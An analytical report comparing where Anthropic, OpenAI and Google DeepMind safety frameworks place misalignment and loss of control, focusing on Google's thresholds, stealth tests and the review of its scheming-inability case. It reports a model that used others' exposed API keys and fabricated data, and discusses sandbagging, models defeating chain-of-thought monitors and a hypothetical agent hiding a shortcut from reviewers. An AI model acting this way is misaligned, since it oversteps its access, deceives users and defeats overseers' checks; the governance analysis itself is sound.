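# Where misalignment and loss of control sit in the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

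## What are frontier safety frameworks, and what does it mean to give a risk its own category?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer names the severe harms its most capable models could cause, describes the level of ability at which each harm becomes a real possibility, and states what the company will do when a model reaches that level. This report compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which covers the Claude models; OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers the models behind ChatGPT; and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers the Gemini models from its laboratory Google DeepMind.

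METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its policy that September. Sixteen companies promised to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks began as voluntary promises, and Anthropic still describes its own as voluntary, although California law now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

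The frameworks cover only risks of very serious harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Google distinguishes severe harm from lesser, "significant" harm but quantifies neither.

### How a framework works

A risk domain is a category of severe harm with its own thresholds and duties. OpenAI calls its risk domains Tracked Categories and has three: cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement. The cybersecurity category is based on a threat model, an account of how the harm would come about. Bottlenecks such as the need for skilled labour currently hold attackers back, but a model that automated the work would remove those bottlenecks, and attacks would multiply.

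OpenAI derives capability thresholds from the threat model. Each threshold describes a level of ability that triggers duties. For instance, a model reaches the "High" cyber threshold if it can run a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. One way to reach "Critical" is to be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help.

OpenAI then evaluates the model with automated tests whose pass marks are fixed in advance. It runs them on a version of the model that almost never refuses, since a determined attacker might find a way around the refusals. Experts may follow up with slower studies. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, reads the reports and makes a recommendation.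 OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, with oversight from a board committee.

OpenAI followed this sequence in 2026 with Astra, a model it had not yet released. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that on 7 August OpenAI announced a pause in internal work on Astra until the work met stricter security controls; its tests suggested that the model might be at the Critical cyber level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold and so needed stronger safeguards. Astra's ability was enough to trigger this requirement, without OpenAI having to show that anyone had misused the model.

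A risk with its own domain gets a threat model, a threshold, a test, a safeguard and someone who has to sign off. Staff can study a risk thoroughly even if it has no domain, but none of their results would automatically oblige the company to act on it.

These frameworks may not firmly bind the companies that write them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reported in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if they neared a red line.

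### Misalignment and loss of control

Misalignment means that a model pursues goals or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The second definition follows the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes. In the code, misalignment is one of several possible sources of loss of control, along with self-replication and self-improvement.

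Misalignment and loss of control can each occur without the other. Misalignment without loss of control is now common. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes six cases that OpenAI disclosed in 2026. In one, a model assigned to look up earnings figures searched for API keys (passwords for software services) that other people had left exposed and used them without permission. When it still could not get the figures, it made them up and presented them as data from the requested source. Nobody intended this behaviour, but OpenAI caught it and wrote it up, and nothing in ITPro's account suggests that anyone had lost the power to correct the model or switch it off.

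So far there is only an argument that humans could lose control of an AI without misalignment. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, hold that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities went far beyond what they can understand, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). For example, a system might sincerely try to do what its overseers want while they approve plan after plan that they cannot judge. They could still shut it down, but they would not know when to. OpenAI's threshold for Critical self-improvement is based on a related worry that AI research could speed up until the company's oversight no longer keeps pace, which also requires no bad intent in the model.

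Better training helps against misalignment but does little about a gap in understanding, so Altman and Brockman propose limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities.

### Why a scheme built for misuse fits them badly

Most domains in these frameworks concern misuse, in which a model helps someone who wants to do harm. Refusals, account bans, identity checks and protection of the model's weights (the files that contain it) against theft keep that person from getting the model's help.

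A misaligned model could cause harm without a malicious user, and checking customers' identities would not prevent that. OpenAI therefore lists separate safeguards for malicious users and misaligned models. To show that it has guarded against malicious users, the company might claim that the model keeps refusing when users try to persuade it otherwise, or that only trustworthy people have access. For a misaligned model, it might claim that the model cannot act on its own, that its values are sound, that overseers would catch it, or that it lacks the permissions to do damage.

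A subtler difference is how Google treats other companies' models. When it weighs a misuse risk, Google may count in its own favour that another company's equally capable model with weaker safeguards is already public, because Google's release then adds little to what attackers can do. The corresponding list for machine learning research and misalignment omits this factor, presumably because another company's untrustworthy model doesn't make Google's more trustworthy.

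A model that works against its developers can also do harm inside the company, before any release. For misuse, by contrast, Google requires deployment safeguards only before external release, and relies on background checks and access limits to deal with ill-intentioned employees. Anthropic expects the near-term danger from misaligned models to be greatest in systems that AI companies use heavily, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors and with the evidence about its own safety. A test just before launch may come months too late to prevent this.

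Propensity is what a model tends to do, as distinct from what it is able to do. A misuse evaluation can ignore propensity because the attacker supplies the intention. For misalignment, both propensity and ability matter, because a model that lacks either the inclination or the ability to sabotage its developers poses little danger.

A model's abilities are easier to measure than its propensity to misbehave. A model that recognises a test can behave well during it, or deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, does set a numerical limit on propensity. According to METR, it requires a model to have a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK before deployment. MASK is a benchmark that compares a model's answers under pressure to lie with its answers to neutral questions. The limit is generous, and lying to a questioner is quite different from sabotaging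 a laboratory.

### What a safety case is

When a threshold alone cannot establish whether a system is safe enough, companies use a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The aviation and nuclear power industries have long used safety cases. Google defines its version as an assessable argument that the company has reduced the severe risks tied to its thresholds to an acceptable level. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of September 2026, calls the safety case an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of those industries will be hard, because new complexity emerges at each new level of AI capability.

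A safety case has a claim (what is supposed to be true), evidence (what people observed) and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. An invented one, cut down to five lines, might run:

- **Claim:** Model M, which writes code for the company's own engineers, will not sabotage the training of its successor without someone noticing in time.
- **Argument:** Sabotage takes both an attempt and an escape from detection, and the company has grounds to think each unlikely.
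- **Evidence on attempts:** M passed up several hundred staged opportunities, and a search of three months of internal logs found no sabotage.
- **Evidence on detection:** Staff planted 100 pieces of sabotaged code, and the monitoring system flagged 98 of them before they took effect.
- **Limits:** The case assumes that M did not see through the staged tests, and it lapses if M receives new permissions.

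A critic would start with the last line. If M recognized the tests as tests, the staged ones in the third line are worth almost nothing as evidence, and the case rests on the logs and the monitor.

Real claims of this kind look similar. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes four that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, will assess at OpenAI: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The second and third depend heavily on the fourth, because finding no subversion is reassuring only if any subversion would have been detected.

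A residual risk assessment, which estimates the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, is less demanding than a safety case. Google requires the assessment at its lower thresholds and adds a safety case only at the higher ones. Which of the two a company must produce for misalignment therefore depends on where its framework places that risk.

### Three placements

Misalignment has a **domain of its own** when a company sets a threshold for misalignment itself, normally with a safeguard and an acceptance rule, which is the condition on which the company may go ahead. Anthropic currently comes closest to this. One of its four thresholds, titled "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for acting alone and for subterfuge.

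However, the acceptance rule is less strict than the title might suggest. Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic itself plans to describe its models' abilities, propensities, monitoring and overall risk in a Risk Report, a periodic public assessment. It expects to meet its own recommendation but does not guarantee that it will. A separate threshold therefore makes someone responsible for the risk and gives it a place in the published record, and can do this without requiring a halt.

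**A concern attached to autonomy or automated research.** In this arrangement, a model triggers extra duties when it becomes good enough at working unaided or doing the job of AI researchers. Misalignment is one reason the company worries about that ability. Google, for example, requires a safety case at its two levels for machine learning research and recommends stricter security for them than for any of its misuse levels. This arrangement misses a model that deceives well but does mediocre research.

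Google has closed part of the gap with a joint domain in its current framework, "ML R&D and Misalignment". The domain has a lower threshold for models that combine situational awareness (the ability to discover and use relevant facts about their own deployment) with stealth (the ability to get around basic oversight). Google calls these lower thresholds Tracked Capability Levels, and its thresholds for severe harm Critical Capability Levels. Google periodically assesses the residual risk of models at the stealth threshold, and these assessments also cover high-risk use inside Google. It requires a safety case only at the ML R&D levels.

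OpenAI uses the term **Research Category** for abilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet its five criteria for tracking. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Four of the five Research Categories bear on misalignment or control: long-range autonomy, sandbagging, autonomous replication, and undermining safeguards. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for its Research Categories and to publish summaries where feasible. These categories have no thresholds, and so no acceptance rule.

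In OpenAI's framework, thresholds in other risk categories can still trigger duties concerning misalignment. A model at the High cyber threshold needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI also says it might respond to long-range autonomy with a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that reaches High or Critical in a Tracked Category. Neither measure would apply to a model that schemes but stays below every tracked threshold.

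At the end of 2025, few companies' frameworks gave these risks their own category. Of the twelve policies in METR's comparison, three list misalignment or loss of control among the threats they cover. Google DeepMind's lists misalignment, while xAI's and that of Naver, a South Korean internet company, list loss of control. Microsoft's "advanced autonomy" category and the autonomous replication category of Magic, a small developer of coding models, are similar. The count is now out of date, because METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which predates the current threshold, and the Future of Life Institute has since credited Meta with loss-of-control provisions. If no other company has changed its policy, a reasonable guess for mid-2026 is five of the twelve.

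OpenAI's entry in the table below is the most likely to change. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in August 2026 the company announced it was rewriting its framework. The posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* page include no new version.

| Company | Version and date | Where misalignment sits | What follows from that |
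|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, effective 8 July 2026 | A threshold of its own; it recurs under automated research | An account in Risk Reports; a strong argument against sabotage as a recommendation to the whole industry |
| Google | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | A joint domain with machine learning research, with a lower threshold for stealth and situational awareness | Residual risk assessments at the lower threshold; a safety case at the research levels |
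| OpenAI | 2, 15 April 2025 (under revision) | Research Categories; human control also figures under AI self-improvement | No threshold of its own; safeguards against misalignment once a model reaches High in cybersecurity |

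## How has Google DeepMind written misalignment into its framework?

Google has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework since May 2024. The first listed misalignment as future work. The second had a section on misalignment with its own thresholds, which Google relabelled as illustrative in the third. The current version, 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, folds that section into a domain shared with automated AI research. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reported on 23 September that Google DeepMind still listed no newer version.

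### Version 1.0: autonomy as a kind of misuse

Google DeepMind (2024) started with four risk domains: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, and machine learning R&D (research that improves AI models). The autonomy domain had a single Critical Capability Level (CCL), Google's term for a threshold of severe harm. A model would reach this level if it could acquire resources on its own and use them to run and sustain extra copies of itself on rented hardware.

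Google DeepMind defined this domain as "risks of the misuse" of highly capable agents, even though the description sounds like a model out of control. Its explanation was about bad actors, who would be hard to stop if they had a model that could adapt to obstacles and pay for its own operation. It treated machine learning R&D similarly, worrying that someone would get hold of a model that speeds up AI research and use it to build other powerful systems.

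The framework mentioned misalignment only at the end, in a list of possible additions that also included chemical and nuclear risks. Google DeepMind wrote there that systems "acting adversarially against humans" might call for new evaluations and controls. A model that copied itself without being asked would still have met the autonomy threshold, which was based on ability, regardless of motive. But the safeguards for that threshold were protection against theft, filters on user requests, and training to refuse, which all do little against a model acting on its own initiative.

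### Version 2.0: deceptive alignment

Google removed the autonomy domain in February 2025. A footnote in *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) explains that a new section on misalignment now covered most of the advanced risk, and that the remaining misuse risk needed no special safeguards on deployment. Google DeepMind (2025) called the new section an "industry leading approach" in its announcement.

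The section was titled "Deceptive Alignment", a term researchers usually use for a model that appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Google used it more broadly, for the risk that AI systems purposefully undermine human control, which would include open resistance. Google did not say how likely this was.

Google built its two thresholds around instrumental reasoning, which is reasoning about which steps serve a goal, including steps that concern the model's own oversight. For example, a coding agent that has to make a set of tests pass might work out that a reviewer reads only some of its changes, and put a forbidden shortcut in a file the reviewer rarely opens. The agent would need situational awareness to work out how the review operates, and stealth to get the shortcut past the reviewer.

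- **Instrumental Reasoning Level 1.** The model has enough situational awareness and stealth that, without further safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google's proposed mitigation was an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts, and looks for illicit instrumental reasoning. Google would use the monitor in high-stakes deployments.
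- **Instrumental Reasoning Level 2.** The model has enough situational awareness and stealth that Google cannot detect or rule out the same outcome even while it monitors the relevant outputs. In place of a mitigation, Google wrote "Future work" and said that it was researching approaches.

The wording puts the burden of proof on Google, because a model reaches level 1 unless Google can rule out that it is able to undermine human control.

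Google also described the safety cases it expected developers to make. For a weak model, the developer would argue that the model falls below level 1 and so could not substantially undermine control even if it tried. For a stronger model, the developer would argue that the monitor is good enough to catch malicious behaviour. The developer would have to support this argument with a control evaluation, in which a red team tests whether the safeguards hold against a model trying to defeat them. Once neither argument succeeded, the model had reached level 2.

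This was a demanding standard because the case had to hold "even if the model were trying to meaningfully undermine human control", so a developer could not meet it by showing that its model seemed well behaved. That was a good choice, given how hard it is to measure what a model is inclined to do. But Google committed to the standard only weakly, introducing the passage with "Looking forward" and describing what AI developers "should" do.

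### How Google DeepMind's researchers separate misuse from misalignment

Two months later, researchers at Google DeepMind published a much longer account of the same problem, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Rohin Shah, who had helped write version 2.0, led the large group that produced it. The paper concerns artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of mental tasks.

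Shah and colleagues distinguish misuse from misalignment by who the adversary is. Misuse occurs when a user instructs an AI system to cause harm that the developer did not intend, and misalignment occurs when the system itself knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. One of their examples of misalignment is a system that confidently gives answers it knows are wrong, but which survive its overseers' scrutiny.

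The word "knowingly" excludes ordinary mistakes from misalignment. If an AI system running a power grid overloads a line because it did not know the line needed maintenance, Shah and colleagues call that a mistake. They also set aside structural risks, where harm comes from many people and systems interacting and no single one is at fault.

The developer tries to prevent misuse by keeping dangerous abilities away from people who would abuse them. To address misalignment, it first tries to train a model without harmful goals, partly through amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work they could not judge unaided. In case the training fails, the developer also limits the model's permissions and monitors what it does, much as a company would with an employee it does not trust.

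According to the paper, misuse and misalignment can mix. A misaligned model might, for example, recruit a human accomplice to steal its weights. The distinction still matters in Google's framework. In versions 3.0 and 3.1, the footnote on misuse safeguards refers readers to the paper's section on misuse, while the footnote on safeguards for machine learning R&D refers them to its section on misalignment.

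### Version 3.0: a weaker section and a stronger duty elsewhere

In September 2025, Google announced version 3.0 as an expansion of its Frontier Safety Framework. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the new version addressed future scenarios in which misaligned models might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. The press covered this, including Axios in *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

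Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) weakened the section on misalignment. The section, titled "Misalignment (Exploratory Approach)", keeps both instrumental reasoning levels with their definitions unchanged. Google had already used the word "exploratory" in version 2.0, but it now also calls the levels "illustrative only" and declines to give them explicit risk acceptance criteria, the conditions under which it may go ahead with a model.

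Version 3.0 also weakened the framework's treatment of misalignment in several other ways. Google left misalignment off its list of domains where it thought severe risks were most likely to arise, citing the domain's exploratory nature in a footnote. It set no security requirements for the two levels. In version 2.0, Google had said it believed monitoring the chain of thought was an effective mitigation at level 1. It now called this "one possible mitigation", which "may be applied" in high-stakes internal deployments. It also removed the passage on safety cases and control evaluations, including the requirement that the argument hold against a model trying to escape control. Nothing in the misalignment section required Google to act if a model reached level 2.

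Google also added misalignment to its requirements for automated research. Version 2.0 had treated machine learning R&D as a misuse domain. Google then gave it a separate section and acknowledged that a model able to accelerate AI research may also be better able to undermine human control. It added that developers may be tempted to deploy such a model more widely, which raises the risk further. Flynn and colleagues mentioned the model's "potential for undirected action" and the likelihood that developers would use it in their own work on AI.

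A safety case for one of these models therefore had to address misalignment as well as theft and abuse. Google said the case could consider the likelihood of misalignment, the model's propensities, past incidents, and whether the model could get round the safeguards. The suggested safeguards included monitoring, auditing, alignment training and limits on what the model could access. Google also extended the review to large-scale internal deployments, so it could be required before customers had access to the model.

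This duty was stricter than anything in the misalignment section. But it depended on a model's research ability, so a model could be very good at evading oversight without triggering it.

### Version 3.1: the same threshold in a lower class

In April 2026 Google merged the two sections into one domain, "ML R&D and Misalignment", which now appears in the main list of risks. Its definition in the *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) refers to models' "misaligned propensities" as well as their research abilities.

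The domain has two tiers. The lower tier is the Stealth and Situational Awareness Tracked Capability Level (TCL), which covers significant but not severe harm. The upper tier has two CCLs for automated research. Rijo counts five CCLs and two TCLs in the whole framework. Of these seven thresholds, only the stealth TCL defines an ability specific to misalignment.

Its definition is the same as that of Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, except that the model must be able to "discover" rather than "work out" relevant details of its deployment setting. The consequences of reaching the threshold have changed far more than the wording.

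| | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the threshold | Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 | Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 (illustrative) | Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL |
| Class of harm | Severe | Severe | Significant |
| Monitoring of the chain of thought | Proposed for high-stakes deployments | Possible in high-stakes internal deployments | One example of a safeguard to add if the risk is otherwise unacceptable |
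| Basis for accepting the risk | A safety case, as an expectation for the future | None stated | A residual risk assessment |
| Next misalignment threshold | Instrumental Reasoning Level 2 | Instrumental Reasoning Level 2 (illustrative) | None |

### What became of Instrumental Reasoning Level 2

Version 3.1 no longer has a threshold for a model that can undermine human control while its developers monitor it. Google's change log lists the merger but not the removal of this threshold. Version 3.1 also omits the earlier statement that Google is researching approaches to such models.

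Part of the old idea remains in the residual risk assessment. Google says the assessment could consider how likely it is that someone, or the model itself, will circumvent, deactivate or subvert the safeguards. A model that could reliably fool the monitor ought to do badly on this point. Google would then have to find other safeguards or keep the model out of the deployments the rule covers.

This arguably makes level 2 unnecessary. Level 2 never had a mitigation attached, and an assessor who must regularly check whether the monitor still works may notice a gradual decline that a single threshold would miss.

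I think the loss of level 2 still matters because the level was a public marker, a reason that has little to do with mitigation.

Google had specified in advance when its main safeguard would stop being enough, and had classed reaching that point as a matter of severe harm. Under version 3.1, a model that evades its monitor stays in the "significant" class and needs no safety case unless it also reaches one of the research thresholds.

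In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi reads Google's safety report on that model as showing that the model can often defeat chain-of-thought monitoring when motivated to, although this hurts its performance on hard tasks. It is unclear whether that would have amounted to level 2, because Google also monitors the model's actions.

### What Google has to do, and when

The stealth TCL triggers periodic residual risk assessments, but Google does not specify how often it will do them. They may cover the model's propensities, its abilities and Google's defences against it. If they show that the risk from high-risk internal deployments is unacceptable, Google adds safeguards.

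Google defines a high-risk internal deployment as use by its own employees that could enable severe threat scenarios, such as building internal security infrastructure or automating machine learning R&D. Version 3.0 referred to "large scale" internal deployment, so the test is now the deployment's purpose rather than its size. The definition would now cover five engineers who use a model to rebuild Google's access controls, but presumably not thousands of employees who use one to summarise meetings.

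Google can accept the risk at the TCL if it finds that its safeguards have reduced the risk of significant harm to an acceptable level, or if it judges that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would make it dangerous. The second option reverses version 2.0, in which the safety case had to assume that the model was hostile. It also rests on weaker evidence, because models can recognise tests. At the research thresholds, Google may take propensities into account but cannot accept the risk on that basis alone.

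A safety case becomes necessary only at a CCL, and the domain has two:

- **ML R&D acceleration level 1** applies to a model that Google has already used to speed up its work on AI, so that progress has become substantially faster than it was in the past.
- **ML R&D automation level 1** covers a model able to "fully automate the work of any team of researchers" who try to make Google's AI more capable, at roughly comparable total cost.

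The acceleration threshold has become vaguer and now applies at a later stage. In version 1.0, it covered a model that could accelerate research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. Version 2.0 covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate development, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 pace. Since version 3.0, the definition has included no figure and has covered only a model that "has been used" in this way.

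It is sensible for Google to look at how much a model has actually accelerated its research. Google does not expect outsiders to put much more effort into automating AI research than it does, so its own progress is good evidence of what a model can do. For misalignment, though, this evidence comes late, because by the time a model has substantially accelerated Google's research, it has probably spent months in the kind of internal work where sabotage would do the most damage. Google sets alert thresholds slightly below each Critical Capability Level (CCL) as a warning, and a model that crosses one gets a response plan, but that plan need not include a safety case.

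The rule for internal use has a similar problem. Once a model has reached a threshold in this domain, Google may not begin an external or high-risk internal deployment until "the appropriate governance function" accepts the residual risk. But Google's only fixed deadline for checking whether a new model has reached a threshold is the model's first external deployment. Google says it runs its risk process "as appropriate" throughout development, so it may well find out earlier, but it has not committed to testing a model before Google's own staff start using it for high-risk work.

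The rule on deployment safeguards does not cover further development. Google must still be satisfied that the weights are secure, but it can keep training a model it would consider too risky to deploy. This is partly defensible, because a model in training may have little access to anything valuable, and more training may be the way to correct it. Earlier versions were more cautious. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind said that if a model reached its evaluation thresholds before safeguards were ready, it would pause further deployment or development, or introduce additional protocols. In version 2.0, Google said that a response plan "may involve" such a pause. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 contain no equivalent sentence.

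### Is misalignment better placed after the merger?

Google has not explained why it combined the two domains. A staff member at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, writes in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the two risks presumably have similar threat models and need similar mitigations. This explanation is largely convincing. A model that does AI research inside Google is well placed to commit sabotage, so it makes sense to demand the most evidence about its intentions there.

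The merger also gave the misalignment threshold its first acceptance rule. Version 3.0 gave Google no stated basis for deciding what to do if a model met Instrumental Reasoning Level 1. Now somebody has to judge the remaining risk acceptable before such a model goes to customers or into high-risk internal work. The Gemini 4 Argon safety report, as thezvi quotes it, already includes the misalignment TCL among the thresholds that Google could not rule out the unmitigated model approaching.

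The drawback was that the threshold moved to a lower class of harm. In a note added to their post in April 2026, Flynn and colleagues describe TCLs as a way to spot "potential less extreme risks sooner". Yet the threshold still describes a model that might significantly undermine human control, which Google had previously treated as a possible route to severe harm.

In Google's defence, level 1 was meant to mark the point where the risk begins. A model that can get past basic oversight may lack both the skill and the access to do much harm. On this view, the danger becomes severe only when the model is also very capable, and the research CCLs are meant to identify that point. The lower class may also make Google more candid. Admitting that a model has reached a TCL has milder consequences than admitting that it has reached a CCL, so staff have less reason to argue that a borderline model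 falls short.

Research ability is not a very good proxy for the ability to do severe harm, but the defence depends on its being a good one. A misaligned model that is an excellent hacker but an ordinary researcher might reach Google's cyber CCL. Google, however, treats cyber as a misuse domain and requires deployment safeguards there only before external release. Inside the company, only the stealth TCL would require Google to assess the model's own intentions, and no safety case would have to address them. Under Shah and colleagues' distinction, the same hacking ability needs one defence when the user is the adversary and another when the model is, but Google's cyber domain provides only for the first case.

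How well the lower tier works will therefore depend on judgement, and Google concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". The framework has also become less clear about who makes those judgements. Version 2.0 named three internal councils that might review a response plan, including the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council. Version 3.1 has a new section on governance but names no body, and the GovAI reviewer objects that it does not say who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

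The reviewer also objects to the stealth TCL itself, "arguably the most important TCL to get right". It is defined by what Google "cannot rule out", which depends on how hard Google looks and how much doubt it will tolerate. Two careful teams could examine the same model and disagree about whether it had reached the threshold, and the framework does not specify which evaluations would decide the question.

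## How does Google test for stealth and situational awareness, and what has it found?

Google's framework does not specify which tests decide whether a model has reached the stealth threshold, but the company has described its tests elsewhere. Google identifies the abilities a model would need to undermine human control and gives it small tasks that require them. These tests are indirect, because the only conclusive test would be to let the model try to undermine human control.

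Google calls such tests early warning evaluations and uses them to judge how close a model is to a threshold. It gives the model tools and extra computing power so that the results reflect what people could build with it. Each Critical Capability Level has an alert threshold that gives early warning, but the stealth threshold, which is a Tracked Capability Level (TCL), does not.

### What the tests measure

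Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the tests in a 2025 paper, which Google still cites in version 3.1 as a reference on safety cases. They expected a misaligned model to do severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), they argued that doing so would require basic situational awareness and "top human-level stealth", meaning the model would have to evade oversight about as well as the most skilled people can.

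The situational awareness tests check whether a model can reason about itself as an agent in a particular environment and act on its conclusions. In one test, a setting limits how much the agent can write at a time, but the task needs a longer answer. The agent succeeds only if it notices the limit and changes the setting.

In the stealth tests, the model has to reach an objective without raising suspicion. In one test, it acts as a customer support agent that must resolve as many tickets as possible. It could work faster by breaking the rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. To get a top score, the model must understand how the checking works. The testers supply the devious objective, so the score measures the model's ability to deceive but not its inclination to do so.

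The set of tests has changed over time. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists five stealth tests and seven situational awareness tests. By November 2025, Google was using eleven situational awareness tests. Its Gemini 3 Pro report gives the number of stealth tests as five in one part and four in another, and scores the model out of four. The results come from 50 attempts, with software that gets the model to reason step by step and reflect on its progress.

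### The argument from inability

Phuong and colleagues used the tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spent about four person-months examining this argument from outside the company. In outline, it runs:

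1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
2. The tests are good proxies for these two abilities.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro does poorly on the tests, so it lacks at least one of the abilities.
4. It therefore cannot cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its intentions.

The argument is attractive because the developer needs to show only that the model lacks one of the two abilities, without having to prove that it is well-intentioned. Barrett and colleagues praise the argument for its clarity and call Google DeepMind's decision to release the tests publicly "commendable", but they find gaps at every step.

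Good test results can't make up for doubt about step 1. If step 1 is true, harm requires both abilities, so:

P(harm) ≤ P(step 1 is false) + P(the model has both abilities)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that a model could do severe harm without great stealth. Even if the tests proved that the model was incapable of stealth, the argument could not show that the risk was below 5%.

Phuong and colleagues compared AI systems to employees. They reasoned that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI under comparable oversight would need similar skill at stealth to cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues reply that AI systems work faster than employees, may produce more than people can review, and can all fail in the same way at once.

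They also offer two counterexamples in which one bad change got through ordinary controls without anyone having to hide it. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

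The Knight Capital example is weaker than it looks because Knight lost less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers themselves set as the financial threshold for severe harm. CrowdStrike does meet that threshold. But both cases were accidents, and engineers catch most bad changes before they do damage. To get a harmful change past them, a model would need some skill at making it look harmless, though probably not the skill of the best human saboteurs. How much it needs depends on its access. A model that can push updates to millions of machines needs less stealth than one whose every change goes through three reviewers.

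This makes the intended deployment important, but Phuong and colleagues refer to "internal deployment" without specifying which teams would use the model or who would check its work. The term could cover many uses, since Google has about 185,000 employees, including some who maintain Android, Chrome and Search.

When a model fails an easy test, that can be strong evidence that it would also fail at a harder task. But this inference works only if the real task is at least as hard as the test in every way that matters. In deployment, a model may have better tools and more accumulated context than it had in the test, which could make some forms of deception easier. It could also choose when to attempt deception, so its best test result may matter more than its average.

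Barrett and colleagues consider the situational awareness tests narrow, and the stealth tests less independent of one another than one would expect from their number. They judge that the results moderately support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks these abilities on the tasks Google designed, but only weakly support the claim that it would lack them in deployment.

Sandbagging, where a model fails a test on purpose, is a bigger problem here than in most safety arguments because low scores are the main evidence. To fail convincingly, a model would have to recognise the test and hide what it can do, which takes situational awareness and stealth. A model with enough of both could therefore score as low as a model with neither, so the tests would be least reliable for the models it is most important to catch. Barrett and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind gives no proof that the model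 was not sandbagging.

Sandbagging is still not the most likely explanation for the low scores of 2025 models. Google rated 99.98% of Gemini 3 Pro's chain-of-thought transcripts as comprehensible and 99.85% as informative about the model's output. A model that had to plan its failures would probably have left some trace in its reasoning. Google had also calculated most training rewards without looking at the reasoning, so the model had little incentive to disguise it. But the two figures measure only whether the reasoning appears clear and informative, and it can appear that way while leaving something out.

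The argument also won't hold for long. The model is supposed to be safe partly because it lacks situational awareness, but AI companies are actively working to improve that ability because it makes models more useful. Barrett and colleagues want the safety case to specify what behaviour would invalidate it. They could not establish whether Google had used the case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had meant it only as research.

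This paper fits somewhat awkwardly with Google's current framework, which cites it. The framework requires a safety case about misalignment only when a model reaches the thresholds for automated research, and a model that capable is much less likely to be bad at understanding its own situation. By then, Google may no longer be able to argue that the model lacks this ability.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro

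Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached neither of the two instrumental reasoning levels then in its framework, according to the AI Agent Index, an online catalogue of AI agents hosted at MIT.

Google reached the same conclusion about Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The model solved one of four stealth tests and three of eleven situational awareness tests, and Google put it below level 1 and therefore below level 2. Google ran the tests on a similar earlier version and expected the final model to perform about the same.

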